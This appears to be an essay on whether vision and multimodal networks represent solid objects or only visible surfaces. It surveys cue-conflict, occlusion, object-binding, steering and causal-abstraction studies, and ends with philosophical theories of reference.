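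The best-known test puts texture and shape in conflict. Geirhos et al. (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a style-transfer program to give a cat in a photograph the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies images, assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its three most likely answers was a cat.

They made 1,280 pictures of this kind from 16 categories, including cats, bottles and clocks, and showed them to people for 300 milliseconds each. The score ignores any answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture:

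$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the cat and car neuron. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so texture no longer helped it classify them. Its shape share was 81%, so the preference for texture can't be built into the architecture.

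The test does not show that people see objects while these networks saw only surfaces, because both of its cues belong to the facing surface. Elephant skin covers that surface, and the cat's outline marks where it passes out of view. A cat-shaped cushion upholstered in elephant hide could look much the same as the picture, though it has the body of neither animal. Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, but an accurate flat cut-out has those contours too.

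The test would show whether the mug feature responds to glazed ceramic, which is also found on tiles and sinks, or to a mug-shaped outline. If it responded to any glazed surface, that would count against the label "mug". If it responded to the outline, it might still refer to an image pattern, a surface or a whole object.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the transferred skin included colours and bits of outline as well as texture. The program also spread it over the background, so texture filled more of the picture than shape did. People answered by clicking on icons with silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

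Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3 × 3 grid leaves many parts whole, perhaps including a mug's handle, while a 6 × 6 grid breaks up most of them. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

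| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, the form of small parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. CLIP's results are very close to people's.

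The comparison between local shape and texture is weaker than it looks because the two treatments weren't equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the edge structure. A network that relied equally on local shape and texture would therefore probably do worse on the shuffled pictures. Stronger smoothing wouldn't solve this, since it would also blur the edges. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both were given the same pictures.

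Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both studies, partly because a ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks on pictures like the elephant-skinned cats and let them choose from every category they were trained on, the networks' first answer matched the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. On average, about three-quarters of their answers matched neither.

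Their replacement shows each cue separately, using ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. It scores a network by how high it places the right answer in its full ranking. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. The number depends partly on the categories, since harder shapes or easier textures would raise it. But results from two different methods suggest that the original test overstated the preference for texture.

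A third design avoids the problem of unequal treatments. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used 72 pairs of pictures, each pair showing two different animals made from the same patches in different arrangements. Because both pictures contain the same textures and local shapes, only the arrangement can distinguish a bear from a frog. A viewer scores only by identifying both animals correctly, which someone guessing among the nine categories would do about once in 81 attempts.

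Local shape, texture and overall arrangement, the cues in these tests, are all visible from the front. CLIP-style models and DINOv2 preferred shape in the test by Kim and colleagues, but that preference brings them no closer to representing a solid body. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes may not fully capture three-dimensional geometry.

### The tilted coin

A shape in a picture can differ from the shape of the surface it depicts. A coin tilted away from the viewer is round but projects an ellipse onto the eye. In 2020 the psychologists Morales, Bax and Firestone argued that human vision represents this ellipse, which they called the perspectival shape, as well as the coin's real circular shape.

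Morales and colleagues showed people two objects and asked them to find the one that was really an ellipse. The other object was a circle, which sometimes faced the viewer and sometimes was tilted so that its image had the same proportions as the ellipse. People were usually right in both cases but took longer when the circle was tilted. Morales and colleagues thought the tilted circle slowed people down because it shared a perspectival shape with the ellipse. They got similar results in nine experiments, two of which used real objects instead of computer graphics.

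Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived*, reject this conclusion. One of them is Tyler Burge, whose account of perceptual constancy is a theory of perception's distal content. They say that vision science explains perception by representations of distal properties, including an object's shape and tilt, and that the retinal image affects these representations but is not itself perceived.

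Their main objection is that the design makes the tilted circle harder to tell from the ellipse. People can tell a circle facing the viewer from the ellipse by its outline alone, but with a tilted circle they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as shading or the visible edge of the disc, which slows them down whether or not anything interferes. Weaker evidence should also make people less accurate, and in the first experiment accuracy was 94.6% with the tilted circle and 98.5% with the other, a difference that the original article hadn't reported. Across the experiments, the correlation between slower responses and poorer discrimination was 0.91.

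Burge and Burge add that no version of this experiment could remove the problem. If every cue except the outline were the same for the ellipse and the tilted circle, nobody could tell them apart. This seems right, and it undermines the evidence from response times. But it doesn't show that the brain has no representation of the ellipse, because weaker evidence and interference could both slow people down.

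Researchers can run a version of the test on a network without measuring response times, using three pictures.

| Picture | Outline in the picture | Real shape |
|---|---|---|
| Coin facing the camera | Circle | Circle |
| Tilted coin | Ellipse | Circle |
| Elliptical token facing the camera | Ellipse | Ellipse |

If a feature is active for both coins but not the token, it tracks the shape of the surface, not its outline in the picture. If it is active for the tilted coin and the token but not the other coin, it tracks the outline. One layer could easily contain both kinds of feature. The limit that Burge and Burge describe still applies, because a tilted coin and a token that produced identical pixels would produce identical activations.

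Finding an ellipse feature wouldn't settle Burge and Burge's dispute with Morales and colleagues, even for the network. Burge and Burge accept that perceptual states contain effects of the retinal image, and they could say that the ellipse feature is only a step in working out the coin's circular shape. The test separates the image pattern from the facing surface, but it wouldn't show whether the network represents the coin's back or the metal inside it.

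### Shapes that continue behind others

People usually see a mug partly hidden by a cereal box as a whole mug. Psychologists call this amodal completion, in which the viewer represents a hidden part as present although it doesn't appear in the image. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, observe that an opaque object always hides its own back, so it has a part to complete even when nothing stands in front of it. They describe completion as a best guess from current evidence and prior knowledge, and say that it may fill in surfaces and volumes as well as outlines.

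One way to measure completion is to ask people to search among whole squares for a square with a bite taken out of one corner. They find it quickly when nothing fills the bite, but take longer when a disc fits exactly into it, because the target then looks like another whole square, partly hidden by the disc. *MindSet*, a collection of such tests for neural networks, attributes the delay to completion early in visual processing.

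A network that fills in the hidden part of a square should have similar activations for a whole square and for one that appears to be partly behind a disc. Its activations should differ when the disc is moved away to show a square with a piece missing. According to *MindSet* (2024), an earlier study found no evidence of such completion in VGG-16 with these stimuli, but that network dates from 2014, so the result is weak evidence about newer models. Even a positive result would have shown only that the network represents a shape's full outline as well as its visible part. It could not have shown whether the network represents a body or only a surface, because a flat square has no hidden side.

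In 1983 the psychologists Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke tested how four-month-old infants perceive a partly hidden rod. The infants watched the rod move from side to side behind a block, with only its top and bottom in view, until they lost interest. They then saw, without the block, either one long rod or two short ones with a gap between them. They looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that these surprised them and that they had seen the moving ends as parts of one object. When the rod had stayed still behind the block, infants showed no such preference.

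A researcher could run the same test on a video model by comparing its prediction errors for the long rod and the short ones. This would test whether the model represents two visible surfaces or one object that continues behind the block. It wouldn't test whether the model represents a solid body, because a flat strip of card would look the same as the rod.

*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024), a review, describes activity in the primary visual cortex of monkeys that represents the completed part of a partly covered shape. This activity tends to arrive slightly later than the response to an uncovered shape, which suggests that it spreads from elsewhere in the cortex. The review also reports that completion follows simple rules, such as symmetry, even when they conflict with what the viewer knows. For example, the visual system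 might use symmetry to add a second handle to a mug whose handle is on the left and whose right side is hidden behind a box. Evidence that a system completes outlines therefore does not necessarily show that it represents the hidden object's real shape.

Completion doesn't always depend on awareness either. *Perceptual organization in computer and biological vision* (Elder, Peterson and Walther, 2024) describes experiments by Kimchi and colleagues in which people apparently completed the local part of a shape that they weren't aware of seeing. This makes it easier to ask whether a network completes shapes, since the answer needn't depend on whether it has experiences.

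A model trained to fill in masked patches learns to predict what the camera saw there, such as a cereal box rather than the mug behind it, so this training isn't quite practice at completing hidden objects. *OccJEPA* (2026), a method for outlining partly hidden objects in video, therefore starts from a model trained by masking and trains it further on outlines that include the hidden parts. Its success would show that masked training is good preparation for completion, but not that the original model could already complete hidden objects.

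### Which patches belong together

Before a network can represent the hidden part of a mug, it presumably has to represent which visible parts are the mug's. Psychologists call this grouping object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for it in the activations of frozen image models. They trained a probe on pairs of patches to decide whether both patches belong to the same object:

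$$\Pr(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big(x^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, y + b\big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the activations for the two patches. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ reduce them to shorter lists, and the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% with DINOv2, making about 64% fewer errors than that baseline. It reached 84.2% with a classifier, 82.9% with CLIP, and 76.3% with MAE, which learns only by reconstructing hidden patches.

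In a photograph of overlapping deer, the probe separated one deer from another and grouped regions of a single deer that another deer had split. Li and colleagues then made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly grouped patches by individual car. In later layers, it treated all the red cars as the same. When they shuffled the component of the activations that carries this signal among patches, DINOv2's training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675, which suggests that the model uses the signal in its own task.

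Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, reports that the overall accuracy hides a large effect of distance. Two patches of the same object are less likely to count as bound the further apart they are, roughly according to

$$\Pr(\text{same} \mid d) = a e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $d$ is their distance in patches. On one collection of photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 and $c$ about 0.43 for the model DINOv3. The part of the probability above 0.43 therefore halves about every four patches. In the largest objects from another collection, the probability was 0.74 for neighbouring patches and 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. A mug that filled the picture would be only loosely held together.

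Singal doesn't find the decline itself surprising, because nearby patches have similar activations anyway. He puts more weight on the part of the signal that doesn't decline with distance, which seems to follow the kind of object. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating patches from two objects of the same kind than from two objects of different kinds. Comparing the similarity of the activations directly gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points. So when two mugs stand side by side, the signal for "same object" is partly a signal for "same kind of thing". A part such as a handle grouped with the rest of its mug as readily as two patches of the mug grouped with each other. These results come from one researcher's preprint, and the check on CLIP and MAE used a single layer of each.

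Neither study shows that a network represents hidden parts, because both patches in every pair are visible. As in Network Dissection, a patch where a box covers a mug counts as part of the box. Singal found that partly covered and uncovered objects of the same size were grouped equally well. This suggests only that an object in front doesn't disturb the grouping of the visible parts of the object behind it.

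The deer are some indirect evidence. If a network groups two patches of mug on either side of a table leg, it is using more than the continuity of the visible surface. But the patches also share a colour and a kind, which might be enough to group them. A stricter test would compare two pictures of identical mugs, with the visible patches the same distance apart in both. In one, a table leg would cross in front of a single mug. In the other, the leg would hide the gap between two half-visible mugs. If the probe grouped only the patches of the single mug, the network would be using something like how the outlines line up behind the leg.

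Monkeys have cells that contribute to a related judgement about which side an edge belongs to. An edge with light grey on its left and dark grey on its right could be the right-hand side of a light square or the left-hand side of a dark one. Some cells in V2, an early area of the visual cortex, respond differently in the two cases although the edge is the same. These are called border-ownership cells. If the edge between a box and a mug belongs to the box, the mug doesn't end there, so the visual system can represent it as continuing behind the box.

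A border-ownership cell's response changes when only the surroundings of the edge change, so the cell does more than detect a local pattern. The response still depends on the image as a whole, and flat figures on a screen are enough to produce it. This makes it better evidence that a system represents one surface as in front of another than that the system represents a solid body. Elder and colleagues describe Rüdiger von der Heydt's proposal that other cells, called grouping cells, link the edges of one figure into a rough object. Researchers have not found these cells in recordings from three areas where they might have expected them, and von der Heydt suspects that they are elsewhere in the brain.

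### Photographs, drawings and names

An object and its visible surface differ most when the input shows none of that surface, as in a picture of the object's written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. One responds to Donald Trump in all three forms. The paper compares these neurons with cells in the human brain that respond to particular celebrities. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann et al., 2023) reports neurons that connect pictures and words in language models originally trained only on text.

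A mug feature of this kind would be active for a mug, a sketch of a mug and the word "mug" on a sign. The sign has no mug-like surface, so the feature doesn't track facing surfaces. On a historical theory of function, it is hard to argue that the feature refers to facing surfaces and misrepresents the sign. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and responding to the written word could help with that task and so be part of the feature's function.

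It doesn't follow that the feature tracks a solid body in the scene, because it could instead track the category of mugs, or a topic that includes whatever tends to go with mugs. The table shows what we would expect in each case.

| Input | Tracks the kind | Tracks the topic | Tracks a body in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug on a table | Active | Active | Active |
| A sketch of a mug | Active | Active | Inactive |
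| The word "mug" on a sign | Active | Active | Inactive |
| A coffee pot and no mug | Inactive | Weakly active | Inactive |
| A mug that has just gone behind a box | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Active |

Some of CLIP's neurons look more like topic features. The Trump neuron is also weakly active for Mike Pence, his vice-president at the time. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for the actress Jennifer Aniston, but found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her, and labelling it with only her name would miss most of what it does.

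CLIP can also misclassify an object with a written label stuck on it as whatever the label names. A kitchen robot relying on a feature that responds to both mugs and the word "mug" might reach for a cardboard box with "mug" printed on the side. The feature could still be a good detector of the kind "mug" or the topic of mugs, and the mistake would be using it to locate a mug.

Language models provide an even clearer case, because their input can be text alone. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how a language model represents ASCII art, which is made of typed characters, and SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. They found a feature that is active on the eyes of an ASCII face, the eyes in SVG code, and mentions of eyes in prose in several languages. They found similar features for mouths, ears, and whole dogs and cats. They describe the results as preliminary,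 like remarks at a lab meeting.

None of this model's input recorded light from an eye. In an SVG drawing, an eye may be a line of code that gives the centre and radius of a circle. The features depend on the rest of the drawing as well as the circle's form, which is some evidence that the model represents the circle as part of a face and doesn't only detect a local pattern. But a drawn face has no back, and when the same feature is active for the word "eye", its activity doesn't indicate an eye's position in any scene.

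A cross-modal feature may still refer to solid objects in one sense. The word "mug" applies to solid objects even when none is nearby, and a feature that tracks mugs could share that meaning. Similarly, the Trump neuron may refer to the man himself, body included, when the picture contains only his name. But a feature can refer to an object without detecting whether one is present, and a robot needs a feature that detects this. To test for detection, a researcher could write "mug" on a card, put it beside a real mug, and then take the mug away. If the feature stays equally active, it hasn't detected the change.

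## Experiments that change features and observe the effect

A network might detect that someone has taken a mug away and then make no use of the information. To find out whether it uses a feature, researchers change the feature's activity partway through the network's computation and see what happens to the output. Ablation removes the feature, steering adds to it or holds it at a chosen value, and interchange gives it the value it has on another input. If $a$ is a layer's list of activations and $v$ is the feature's unit-length direction, the edits look like this:

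| Edit | New activations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $a-(v\cdot a)\,v$ | The mug feature goes from 3 to 0 |
| Steering | $a+\alpha v$ | With $\alpha=5$, it goes from 3 to 8 |
| Interchange | $a_B+(v\cdot a_A-v\cdot a_B)\,v$ | In picture B, an empty table, it goes from 0 to 3, its value in picture A |

A probe can't replace these experiments. It might read a mug's distance perfectly from one direction in layer 10, but if layer 11 doesn't use that direction, ablating it leaves the output the same. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about language models that refuse harmful requests. Refusal may be decodable from a layer's activations even if they don't affect whether the model refuses. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they do affect refusal under the conditions of the test, but they may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry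 over to new kinds of prompt.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* that Esmati and colleagues (2026) found that, in video generators, how easily a probe could read information from a layer was a poor guide to that layer's causal influence.

An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when researchers remove one part of a language model, other parts can compensate, so the model may have been using the removed part.

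### Moving a motorbike in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether the image generator Stable Diffusion uses a representation of depth. The generator starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has a picture that fits a written prompt. The version they studied was trained on pictures without depth measurements.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617, discarding some such as distorted pictures and black-and-white comic art. Generated pictures have no real scene in which to measure distances, so they used MiDaS to estimate depth in the finished pictures. They used another program, TRACER, to mark the foreground object. They then trained linear probes on 246 of the pictures to predict both programs' outputs from the generator's activations, and tested the probes on the other 371.

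In the table below, overlap is twice the area that the predicted and marked foregrounds share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect prediction has an overlap of 1 and a depth error of 0.

| What the probe read | Foreground overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Generator, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Generator with random weights, step 15 (best layer) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
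| Network that turns the result into pixels, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Network that turns the result into pixels, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

At step 5, one picture of a hotel room was still mostly noise, but the probe could already detect the room's layout. MiDaS failed on the unfinished picture until step 11. The generator therefore seems to determine a scene's layout before it adds the details.

To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues edited its activations:

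1. They took the outline of the foreground object and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide.
2. They ran the generator again with the same prompt and the same starting noise. During the first five steps, they adjusted its activations until the probe's reading matched the shifted outline.
3. They let the generator finish, and used TRACER to find the foreground object in the new picture.

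The researchers made five shifted outlines for each test picture, or 1,855 in all. The median overlap between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. The original object overlapped the shifted outline because a large object moved a short way still covers much of the same area. A similar edit to the depth map during the first three steps gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture. With a series of edits, the researchers made a motorbike move across the picture.

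General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, because damage wouldn't put the motorbike in the place the researchers chose. But both edits concern only what the camera would see. A full-size cardboard motorbike would have the same outline and nearly the same depth map.

The edits may not even have changed distances in a scene, since shifting a depth map sideways also shifts everything in the picture. In a smaller but more direct test of distance, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth map, placed the copy beside the original, and moved it further and further back. The generator drew a second object in the middle distance. But they had already shrunk the copy by hand to fit the rules of perspective, so the second object's smaller size isn't evidence that the generator has learned to draw distant things smaller. They also had too few of these hand-made examples to measure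 the effect across the dataset.

These results support the claim that Stable Diffusion can use a description of visible surfaces to compose a picture. When the motorbike moves, the generator has to draw the road it had covered. Drawing that road doesn't show that the generator represented it before the edit, because the edit comes early enough for the generator to invent a suitable background. The experiments did not measure the far side of the motorbike, its shadow or what would happen if someone pushed it.

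### Rolling balls and robot arms

Researchers can use video generators to test movement as well as position. Kneifl and colleagues used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects, so they knew every speed and force exactly. They added noise to the videos, gave them to three video generators, including Wan 2.1, and trained linear probes on the generators' activations.

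The probes could read a ball's direction well before it was readable from the noisy input. They could also read the strength of gravity, which a probe on the input could barely read even at low noise. The probes worked best at the 1–2% of positions on and around the object. A probe trained on balls still worked when a can replaced the ball, so it wasn't just recognising the training scenes.

Kneifl and colleagues could make the ball roll the other way by adding to the activations the probe's direction for rolling. The activations that the probe reads can therefore affect the motion. This does little to show whether they represent a surface or a whole body, because a ball's front moves the same way as the rest of it. It would be useful to check whether markings on the ball also turned the other way, as they must if it rolls without slipping, though a flat disc rolling on its edge would give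 the same result.

A robot controller has to act on a body, so its output might be more informative. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) studies controllers that turn camera images, written instructions and the robot's own state into movements. It represents each feature as a small group of directions instead of a single one. Steering these features changed what the controller perceived, which object it selected and where it located that object.

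If editing a feature makes a robot arm reach for a different place, the feature helps to locate something, but that could be the whole mug or only its near side. We might be able to distinguish these by how the gripper moves. To grip a mug from the front and back, one finger has to go behind it. If steering a feature made that finger reach 3 centimetres further back while the other stayed where it was, the controller would be using an estimate of the mug's far side.

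Steering can work even when nobody knows what a feature refers to. The method in *SteerAct* (2026) compares a robot's successful and failed attempts at a task, then picks the sparse autoencoder feature whose activity over time best separates them. The choice depends only on which attempts succeeded, so the feature doesn't need a label. *SteerAct* also describes earlier work by Häon and colleagues (2025), who found directions inside controllers that correspond to how fast and which way the robot moves. These internal directions may refer to the arm's own motion rather than to any object the robot sees.

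### One edit and four consequences

Suppose researchers find a feature in a video generator that seems to control how deep an object is from front to back. They take a scene with a wooden block facing the camera and raise the feature until the block should be twice as deep, while its front stays the same. If the feature concerns only the facing surface, nothing else should change either, but if it concerns the whole block, four other things should change by matching amounts.

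| What to check | Result if the block is twice as deep | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden side | The camera moves round and shows a side twice as long | Chen and colleagues did not measure it |
| Cast shadow | With a lamp to the left, the shadow is twice as deep from front to back | Chen and colleagues did not measure it |
| Order of occlusion | A ball rolling past the back of the block now goes behind a vase that it used to pass in front of | Chen and colleagues added objects at chosen distances |
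| Response to a push | The block is harder to tip over | Kneifl and colleagues reversed a rolling ball, without a push |

None of these experiments checked all four consequences of a single edit. The size of each consequence matters because a generator could have learned a separate rule of thumb for each, such as giving bulky things large shadows. Four separate rules would be unlikely to produce a side, a shadow and a path for the ball that all fit a block 8 centimetres deep.

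The hidden side, the shadow and the order of occlusion depend only on the block's outer shape. If all three agreed, that would favour the bounding surface over the facing surface, but a hollow box would give the same results. The push can separate them. If a block has weight $W$, depth $d$ and height $h$, and someone pushes it at the top, the force needed to tip it is

$$F=\frac{Wd}{2h}$$

A solid block that is 10 centimetres high, 4 centimetres deep and weighs 2 newtons tips when pushed horizontally at the top with a force of 0.4 newtons. Doubling its depth also doubles its weight, so the force needed rises fourfold to 1.6 newtons. A hollow box with thin walls gains less weight when its depth doubles, so the force rises less than fourfold. If a generator got this right for both solid blocks and hollow boxes after an edit to one feature, it would be using more than their outer shape.

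Current video generators might fail the push test for reasons unrelated to the feature. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine image-to-video models by changing the physical situation in the input picture, without editing the models themselves. The models rarely produced the right consequences, and sometimes the videos from the original and changed pictures were almost identical even though the change should have mattered. The models were also poor at preserving motion that should have stayed the same, scoring at most about 0.25 to 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. If a model hasn't learned that a deeper block is harder to tip, editing its depth feature can't produce the right answer, so a failed push test would be less informative than a successful one.

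### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment used Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts pictures. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million units. One unit is most active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in several other languages and to pictures of it, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

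In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activity, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives more examples from a version of the model that the company put online for 24 hours. When someone asked how to spend 10 dollars, the model suggested paying the toll to drive across the bridge. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog. It also said it imagined that it looked like the bridge.

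These replies are strong evidence that the unit's topic is the Golden Gate Bridge, and a researcher could hardly have predicted them from the label "red things" or "San Francisco". But they fit several referents. The unit might refer to the steel structure, since the replies mention a toll and a car needs something solid to drive on. It might instead refer to the bridge's appearance, which the model also describes. Or it might stand for the whole topic, because writing about the bridge mentions tolls, cars, fog and its colour. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these checks as qualitative.

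Another feature in the same study is active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English directions. Holding the feature at three times its maximum activation made Claude report an error in correct code. When the code was faulty, setting the feature to a strongly negative value made Claude give the result the code would have produced without the fault. These opposite effects on how Claude treats code support the label "error in code" over "spelling mistake".

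An equally selective test is harder to design for the bridge. A researcher could steer Claude and ask what would be left if workers stripped off all the paint. If Claude answered "the bridge", the unit might only have brought up the subject, while other parts of the network supplied the general knowledge that a bridge remains when its paint is removed.

### Finding the right vehicle

Another set of problems concerns which activity inside a network does the representing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

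One study of a network that computes "exclusive or" found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task perfectly. Each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical operations, for a total of 45,543. The study also matched two ways of computing "exclusive or" to groups of neurons and found 159 matches that passed every interchange test. These included matches for both ways, so the tests couldn't show which one the network was using.

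As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, so a large model trained on many tasks might have fewer interpretations for each task than these results suggest. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

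Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can have the right effect for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons that returns whatever number it receives:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The input normally reaches the output only through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 3, so the hidden activity is (3, 0, 3), and a researcher wants to replace it with the activity for an input of 7. An interchange along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. This is the correct output for an input of 7, but the edit produced it by using the difference in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, and it left $h_3$ unchanged.

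They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on a task that requires identifying which of two people receives something. A score of 100% means that an interchange removes the model's average preference for the right name. An edit along one direction in the eighth layer scored 46.7%, even though replacing that layer's entire activity scored −8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers, the score fell to 13.5%. A direction in the main channel between layers scored 140.7% before the same check and 127.5% after it. This check can therefore distinguish a pathway that the model normally uses from a dormant one that an edit has activated.

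Chen and colleagues' edits could have the same problem. Moving the motorbike shows that Stable Diffusion can respond to a change in those activations, but doesn't by itself show that it normally uses them that way. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and control a model. That is fair if the aim is to edit an image, but to claim that a feature has the function of representing a mug, researchers also need to know what the feature does when nobody edits the activations.

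In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine a more ambitious method, causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm, look for a map between its steps and the network's activations, and run matching interchanges in both. If the outputs agree, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no limit on the map's complexity, some map connects any algorithm to any network that does the same task.

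One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so each layer keeps all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the activations, run the proposed algorithm itself and find activations that lead to the required output, so the computation that researchers wanted to attribute to the network happens in the map.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. But Sutter and colleagues trained maps that reached 100% agreement on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only after the model was fully trained. Restricting the method to linear maps therefore avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not be true of some features.

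### When the vehicle is known and the referent isn't

Suppose researchers overcame all these problems and established that one direction is the mug feature, that the network normally uses it, and exactly what every possible edit to it would do. Each result would have the form

$$\Pr(\text{output}\mid \text{feature set to }3)$$

This expression contains no mention of a mug. Someone who thinks the feature refers to mugs and someone who thinks it refers to undetached mug parts would make the same prediction about the output of each edit, just as they would about the feature's activity for each scene.

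Interventions are more useful for separating a facing surface from a solid body, because the two suggest different effects on an object's shadow and on how it moves when pushed. But we still need a theory of reference to determine how those effects bear on what the feature refers to. Suppose a cut-out activates the mug feature, and a video generator then draws an object with a rounded back and a thick shadow that slides like a heavy mug when a hand pushes it. On a theory such as Millikan's, in which reference depends on how the rest of the system uses a feature, the feature could refer to a solid mug and misrepresent the cut-out. On Neander's theory, in which reference depends on what the feature has the function of responding to, it could correctly represent a mug-like shape, and the error would occur in later layers that infer a body from that shape. Both accounts are compatible with the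 same activations and the same effects of every edit.
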